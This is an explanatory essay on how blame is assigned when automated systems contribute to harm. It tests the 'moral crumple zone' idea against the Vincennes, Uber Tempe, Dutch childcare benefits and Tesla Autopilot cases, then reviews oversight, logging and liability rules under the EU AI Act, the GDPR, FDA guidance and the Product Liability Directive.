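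Lack of control doesn't fully excuse people either. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also rated how aware the driver would be and whether the driver could take control in time. Participants still blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers had little chance of preventing.

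The juror experiments described here all end in harm, so they can't measure how much the outcome matters to jurors. They also vary the AI's answer, the jurors' knowledge or the doctor's routine, but not how much of the case the doctor could see. The factory's stations would allow a more direct test. Some jurors could judge an inspector who accepts a very short item despite a red light, and others could judge an inspector who accepts a covered item despite the same light. By Douer and Meyer's figures, only the inspector who can see the item acts reasonably. Half the jurors in each group would learn that the item was defective, and the rest that it was intact. Comparing their judgments would show whether they cared more about what the inspector could see or about the outcome.

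## What were people shown in four documented cases, and who was held responsible?

The mock jurors judged invented cases, in which the researchers had decided what the doctor or driver knew. After a real accident, investigators have to find that out, and their main witnesses are often the people under suspicion.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for such accidents tends to fall on the wrong person. She compares the nearest human operator in a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She says the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

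The claim is that blame falls on the nearest person and that this person had little control. Both parts can be checked against cases in which official inquiries or courts established much of what people saw.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft by radar throughout its seven-minute flight. The Navy inquiry, published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found that the radar data were accurate. They showed the aircraft climbing steadily, and it was inside its assigned air corridor.

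The captain, Will Rogers, sat in front of large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To see the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and read a number from a small text display on their console. Rogers thought his operators were better trained to read these displays, so he did not usually use his own and relied on what they told him.

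Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks. He learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

Rogers received the aircraft's altitude through two other people. The tactical information coordinator called out reports on an internal voice circuit, and the air warfare officer beside Rogers passed them on. These reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when the coordinator began to report that it was descending. The air warfare officer could have checked this on his console but did not, and he told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds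 after the first report of a descent.

The table compares the radar data with what three members of the crew remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the radar data | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

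The inquiry could not fully explain the false reports. It suggested that the coordinator might have misread his display, or that his listeners might have mistaken the distances he called out for altitudes. Navy medical experts proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. At least one memory of 7,800 feet seems to date from after the attack, since the aircraft fell through that altitude about 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

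The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of another display. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a signal with an identifying code. The airliner sent only a code of the type that both civilian and military aircraft use, and the main computer recorded it correctly. But on the separate display, an operator saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it took off, and for almost 90 seconds the display continued to receive replies from the area around the airport, which the Iranian air force also used. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, but the operator saw it next to the airliner.

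One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the aircraft had not answered the ship's radio warnings, and Rogers took its silence as a sign of hostility. The inquiry later concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the international distress frequency during a busy climb. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

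The captain of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing through 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. The radar data could therefore support that judgment, but his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards his ship.

The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable. It also said that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked.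 Crist's view fits the inquiry better, because the inquiry describes altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in those waters has no hostile intent.

Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner take off towards a gun battle. The Pentagon faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But the Secretary of Defense's memorandum to the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that he ordered the withdrawal of the one administrative censure Crist had reported. Nobody faced disciplinary action. The United States later paid the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million in compensation without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

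The American military was investigating its own conduct, so it had an interest in clearing its officers. But the inquiry published the evidence that makes its conclusion debatable, including the altitude shown on the air warfare officer's console.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

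| Seconds before impact | What the system held | What it passed to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object, classified as a vehicle and not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The same object, reclassified several times as unknown, a vehicle or a bicycle | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, and a plan to steer around it | Nothing |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and no room left to steer around it | Nothing |
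| 0.2 | A collision that the permitted braking could not prevent | An audible alert |

Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The alert came 5.4 seconds after the first detection, partly because the system discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It used those positions to help predict where the object would go. Each time it reclassified Herzberg from a "vehicle" to an "unknown object", it treated her as something that had just appeared and was standing still. It therefore did not detect that she was crossing into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

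The software then suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator intervened. Uber chose this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

An alert at the start of the pause would have been better, but it would have given someone who was looking down only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The earlier failure to work out where Herzberg was going mattered more. Uber also could not have solved the problem by sounding an alert at every first detection, because nearly all of those alerts would have been false.

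Vasquez could see the road through the windscreen, so she did not depend on the alert as an inspector with a covered item depends on the light. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for long periods, and she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone.

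The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes from supervising a system that usually works. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. That person had to watch the road and report unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

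Only Vasquez, however, was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, the prosecutor handling the case found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it if it later decides they were not entitled to it. From 2013 to 2019, it used a risk classification model to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave officials no information about why an application had scored high.

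An official could still read the application, but could not tell how the score related to it. A high score might have come from something the official could check, such as an income that did not match other records, or from something that proved nothing about the family. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who knew that nationality had raised a score could have discounted it, but one who saw only the score might have searched the file harder for mistakes because of it.

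The reviewers' lack of information explains only part of the scandal. Fraud investigators also targeted whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. The tax authority often treated eligibility as all or nothing, so it could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Parents could owe tens of thousands of euros, and many could not find out what they had done wrong. A better display might have helped an official notice that an application was harmless, but it would not have changed the penalty for a small mistake.

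A parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority, the ministers, the parliament that passed the law and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh repayments for years. The government resigned in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

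### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

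McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla blamed his distraction and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and allowed drivers to use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The remaining $43 million or so was Tesla's third of the compensation, which implies total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the families and was not a defendant.

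The two sides also fought over the evidence of what the car had detected. According to a *Washington Post* investigation in August 2025, Tesla told the families' lawyers that it did not have the key crash data. A hacker hired by the lawyers then recovered the data from a computer in the car, and Tesla found a copy on its own servers. The company denied deliberately hiding anything. Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in 243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers challenged the data extraction.

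The families' lawyers used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but had not effectively warned McGee. Such a warning might have helped him. Its absence would not excuse him for looking away from the road, but without the data the jury would have known much less about the car's role in the crash than about his.

Tesla asked the trial court for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a change to the award. Tesla argued that mentions of statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused the request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside.

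Tesla has also cited a pre-trial agreement that it says caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap applied to Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

Bloom's decision is the latest ruling on the verdict, but Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In a brief filed on 9 July 2026, the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

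### Did the blame fall on the nearest person?

| Case | Person closest to the outcome | What that person could have found out | Where formal responsibility fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain, advised by the air warfare officer | The correct altitude, from a console | No penalty for the crew; the Pentagon chiefly blamed Iran |
| Tempe | The operator | That somebody was crossing the road | A conviction for the operator; no charge against Uber |
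| Dutch benefits | The reviewing official | What the application contained, but not the reasons for its score | A fine for the tax authority; the government resigned |
| Key Largo | The driver | That the road ended and an SUV stood beyond it | 67% of the fault to the driver, 33% to Tesla, plus punitive damages |

The Tempe case fits Elish's account best. The operator was the only person convicted, although the NTSB traced part of the cause to the company's decisions. But at first sight, she had more control than Elish's account describes, because she could see the road, the brake worked, and pressing it would have overridden the software immediately.

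How much control the operator had depends on whether control includes the ability to keep paying attention. The NTSB describes prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road. She was still at fault for choosing to look at a screen, but Uber helped make that choice likely, and no criminal court considered Uber's part in it.

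Elish's account fits how people described the Vincennes accident, but not what happened to the people blamed for it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaked findings, that the blame had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis. The inquiry called the system's performance excellent, which was true of the radar. But the system also included the screens, and the inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large ones and make the transponder display follow the selected aircraft. Calling the accident human error protected the reputation of a system whose display had contributed to it. However, the blame did little harm to the people who made the errors, who kept their careers.

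In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, as Elish would predict. But he also had a good deal of control, and the verdict did not protect Tesla. The jury seems to have treated the driver's negligence and Tesla's conduct as separate wrongs that each deserved a response.

The Dutch case contradicts Elish's account most clearly. The reviewing officials had the least chance of anyone in the table to discover what was wrong with the system's output, and the public findings focused on the institutions above them. The authority treated the parents as fraudsters for years while it defended its own procedures, but calling them the crumple zone would stretch the idea well beyond the control rooms and cockpits Elish had in mind, because the parents were the people the system assessed, not its operators.

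Across the four cases, individuals received more of the blame when they could have discovered the problem by looking, which fits ordinary ideas of fairness better than it fits Elish's warning. This pattern is weak evidence about accidents in general, because all four cases were notorious enough to attract a major inquiry or a long trial, which revealed the company's or the institution's part. After a minor accident, an employer may simply record "operator error" and investigate no further, and nobody outside would learn whether the operator had been a moral crumple zone. A fair test would need a sample of routine accident reports, with an independent check of what each operator could have seen.

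### How investigators work out what somebody saw

Investigators need different records to establish what the system held, what reached the person and what the person noticed, and one cannot replace another.

For the Vincennes inquiry, analysts at a Navy laboratory used magnetic tapes of the ship's radar and computer data to plot the airliner's altitude second by second. They also recovered which buttons many of the operators had pressed, including when each operator had selected the airliner. The inquiry discovered from this work that the transponder display had been picking up signals from the wrong location.

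The tapes did not include what the captain and the air warfare officer did at their consoles, because the analysts could not extract data from that part of the system. The inquiry therefore had to rely on the two men's testimony about whether either had called up the airliner's altitude. Its list of recorded voice channels also omits the internal circuit that carried the altitude reports. A recording of that circuit could have shown whether the coordinator called out a falling altitude or distances that others misunderstood.

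Without the tapes, the official account would probably have been wrong, because it would have been hard to doubt four witnesses who agreed. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, although they may not have reached it independently. The ship's report after the attack also put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe repeated much of this in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside it.

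In Tempe, the investigators had a much fuller record. Uber gave them data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The log included the time of the alert, and a camera facing the operator recorded where she was looking. Such footage comes close to settling the question that the Vincennes tapes left open, but it cannot show what a person is reading or thinking. Vasquez's lawyers said that a television programme was only playing in the background on her personal phone, and that she had been looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She was not watching the road in either account, but if she was reading messages from her employer, Uber would bear more of the responsibility.

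The record was this complete partly because the car was a test vehicle that Uber had equipped to collect data for its engineers. The investigators also depended on Uber to hand the data over. The Tesla case shows why this matters, since the families obtained the crash data only after paying someone to recover it from the car.

When Dutch parents asked for their files to find out why the authority had accused them, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Where a reviewer had seen a score without reasons, even a perfect copy of the screen would not have explained the score. To find out why the model had selected a particular family, an investigator would need the version of the model in use that month and the data it had held about them. Legal duties to keep logs can help only if they cover what the system calculated as well as what it displayed.

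When a system's data are lost, the remaining account of an accident tends to make the person closest to it look more responsible than a complete account would. That person usually leaves visible evidence, such as a pressed button, a phone in the hand or a signature on a decision. What the system detected but failed to display appears only in its data, which the manufacturer or the employer normally controls. Without those data, an investigator can still describe the person's mistake in detail but can only guess at what the system did wrong.

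## What does the law require people to be shown, and how does that affect liability?

After an accident, the manufacturer or the employer often controls the only record of what a system detected. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep some of these records, and to give the people who oversee certain systems a way to disagree with those systems' outputs. Other laws determine who pays when someone is harmed, and they differ in how much weight they give to what the user could see.

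### Duties under the AI Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For the recruitment tool described earlier, the supplier would be the provider and the municipality would be the deployer. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

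The European Commission publishes the Act online, article by article. The table summarises the articles that affect what people can find out.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically records events | Whoever holds the logs |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, risks, output and logs | The deployer |
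| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that lets people interpret, override and stop the system | The people who oversee it |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, logs kept for at least six months, and notice to the people affected | Overseers, investigators and the people affected |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request |

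Of the four cases in the previous section, only the Dutch benefits model would clearly be subject to these duties if it were introduced today. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation. The factory's light would probably not count as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control does not perform a safety function.

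*Article 13* requires the provider to state the accuracy a deployer can expect, "including its metrics", but does not specify which metrics. Overall accuracy would not be enough, since a disconnected warning light is right 99.9% of the time if one item in 1,000 is defective. To work out how often a flag is right, a loan officer needs the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the proportion of applicants who default. The article also requires information for interpreting the output "where applicable", so good instructions would include the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

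*Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The list does not mention any evidence about the case apart from the output. A recruiter who sees only scores could therefore know how accurate a ranking usually is and have the power to reverse it, but have no way to spot a plausible score that is wrong. A court could still decide that such oversight is not effective. That would be the better reading, because the power to reverse a ranking is of little use to a recruiter who can't tell when to reverse it.

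The article also requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, because the radiologists and students in the earlier experiments had been told or shown how accurate their systems were and still gave the output the wrong weight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) also examines what it describes as an asymmetric division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer controls many of the conditions that encourage the bias, such as how many cases each person has to review in an hour.

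For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on street cameras, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and they erred independently, both would confirm only 4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both were looking at the same blurred image, the figure would be 12%. National or EU law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is considered disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

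### What the logs would contain

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, which should cover much of what the system calculated. It does not expressly require a record of what the person was shown on screen. For remote identification systems, the minimum log contents include who checked each match, but not how long they looked at it or what else they could see.

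*Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs are on the provider's servers, a municipality may have nothing to keep, although the Act gives providers a similar duty for logs they control. Both must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a lawsuit, because an injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim in the EU after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A deployer that deleted its logs after seven months could have met the minimum and still have destroyed the best evidence of what its employee saw.

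Companies also need to be able to find the logs they keep. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems concerned, or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Duties that have not started yet

The duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The Commission's online edition of the Act contains no later change to these dates.

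For some systems, the delay will be much longer. The duties do not cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that having one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A supplier that sells a recruitment tool to one company in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged tool to other private companies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a municipality would eventually get information that a private employer might never receive.

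It is less clear whether *Article 86*, the right to an explanation, applies yet. The amendment did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify those systems as high-risk. A rejected applicant could argue that the list itself is already in force, and the deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The deployer's argument seems slightly stronger, because otherwise the Act would require deployers to explain systems before it required providers to give them the information to do so.

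The right may also achieve little once it does apply. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that it will remain secondary to an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output. It could therefore help someone whose case a human reviewer approved in a few seconds. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, insists that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Article 86's wording, "clear and meaningful", allows that interpretation but does not guarantee it.

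### When a credit score is the decision

Two judgments under the GDPR already affect how much legal weight a human's sign-off carries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent.

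SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, so its own work did not fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

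In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges were also concerned about who had the information needed to explain the score. According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, they reasoned that the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA if SCHUFA had made no decision, and that the lender generally could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has that information.

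The Court's test and the ResQu calculation both depend on whether the human decision follows from the machine's output, but they can give different results. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low scores, and the bank refuses 98% of them. If it also accepts 98% of applicants with high scores, ResQu puts the bank's share in the decisions at 0.14. If it instead studies the high scorers carefully and accepts only half of them, its share rises to 0.69. Applicants with low scores are no better off in the second case, because the bank still refuses 98% of them. The Court's test is therefore more useful to them than ResQu, which averages over all applicants.

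The Court did not specify what percentage of refusals counts as drawing strongly on a score. According to Michalsons, a law firm, it sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. A similar argument could apply to the recruitment tool in its maximal use, where the ranking alone would eliminate most applicants, but the Court has ruled only on credit scores.

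In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, reports that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

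The Court required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, because the explanation must cover what was "actually" applied. The Court rejected a complex formula as an explanation, because most people could not understand it. It suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, an agency could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether the agency had the right address history.

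If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The customer has a right to an explanation, but the judgment does not require the agency to give the same explanation to the phone company's employee before the employee refuses the contract, when an explanation could still prevent the mistake.

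### How a display can turn software into a medical device

In the United States, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on what it shows the clinician. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate the software as a device if it meets four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, must display or analyse medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

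Suppose a program uses a patient's record to suggest drugs for high blood pressure. Its calculation and suggestion are the same in both versions below.

| What the doctor sees | Can the doctor review the basis? | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider drug A or drug B" | No | A medical device |
| The same words, with the blood pressure and kidney results used, the guideline applied, and a note that the potassium result is missing | Yes, if the explanation is clear and complete enough | Not a device, if it meets the other three conditions |

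A developer who tidied the second screen by removing its explanation could therefore bring the software under the FDA's rules for devices without changing any of its calculations.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions, including that the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its enforcement policy without asking Congress.

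AI systems that read X-rays and mammograms are devices because they analyse images, however much they show the radiologist. Software for urgent decisions is likely to fail the fourth condition even with a better explanation, because the clinician may not have time to review it.

The FDA's test concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, which may differ from what they actually do. In the experiments on explanations, people often agreed with a wrong answer more readily when it came with reasons. Software could therefore show its reasoning, avoid regulation as a device and still increase overreliance. The test also does not determine who pays if the patient is harmed. A court hearing a malpractice claim would still ask whether the doctor had taken reasonable care.

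### Suing the manufacturer and suing the user

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm that a defective product causes, even if nobody at the company was careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways.

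If the person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

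The disclosure rule would have mattered in a dispute like *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the families had to recover crash data from the car themselves. Under the Directive, a company that withheld such data after a court order would face a presumption against it. The rule helps less if the system never recorded what it displayed.

A negligence claim against the user depends on how that person acted. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe the usual elements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal for EU-wide rules on fault-based claims involving AI, so national law still governs these claims.

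| | Claim against the manufacturer | Negligence claim against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Main issue | Was the product as safe as people were entitled to expect? | Did the user take reasonable care? |
| Importance of the display | Poor information can help to show a defect | It affects what a reasonable person would have noticed |
| Access to evidence | Court-ordered disclosure, with a presumption if the manufacturer does not comply | National rules |
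| Harm covered | Injury, and damage to property or data outside purely professional use | Varies by country, and can include other losses |

Suppose the blood pressure program recommends a dose without a kidney result it needs, and the dose injures the patient. If the screen did not show that the result was missing, the patient would have a good argument that the program was defective. The doctor could argue that nothing on the screen indicated a problem, but might still be negligent if the gap was easy to find in the patient's record. If a clear warning appeared above the dose, the claim against the doctor would be stronger and the claim against the manufacturer weaker. If the warning was in grey text at the foot of the screen, both claims might succeed, because the manufacturer could have expected busy doctors to miss it and a careful doctor might have read it.

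In that last case, the Directive does not let the manufacturer pay the patient less because of the doctor's mistake. The manufacturer may have to pay in full and then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. An inattentive driver hurt by a defective car could therefore lose some or all of the compensation, but the driver's inattention would not reduce the compensation owed to a pedestrian hit by the same car.

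The Directive does not help everyone harmed by a bad decision. Someone wrongly refused a job or a loan has usually suffered no injury or property damage, so they have to rely on data protection, discrimination or contract law instead. People often need an explanation of the decision before they can claim compensation or take legal action, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium).

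The delay to the AI Act also temporarily weakens the Directive. Once Article 14 applies, an injured patient might use a breach of it to trigger the presumption of a defect, if the court accepts that the article was meant to prevent that kind of injury. For AI in medical devices, the Directive will apply almost 20 months before Article 14 does. Even after that, Article 14 may not cover devices whose design has not changed since that period.

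### Do oversight duties protect the public or shift the blame?

Supporters of oversight duties can point out that Article 14 of the Act, which aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, places the first duty on the company that designs the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an employer gave a reviewer three seconds per case, a regulator could hold the employer responsible for the lack of support. The Act's fines apply to companies and other operators, so an employee who misses an error is not liable under it just for being the overseer. A self-employed doctor might be both the overseer and the deployer, and so could be liable.

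Critics reply that a human overseer can make an unsafe system look acceptable. One, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Custers and colleagues list the problem Elish described, that blame falls on the nearest person, among the gaps in liability law. The Act could make such blame more likely in a negligence case, because a claimant's lawyer could show that the overseer had training, authority, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and ask why they did not press it. This evidence would not prove that the overseer could have recognised the error.

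The wording supports the critics on one important point, because it requires overseers to understand the system and have authority over its output but never clearly requires independent evidence about the case. The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now "support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement of competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, but applies only from the postponed dates.

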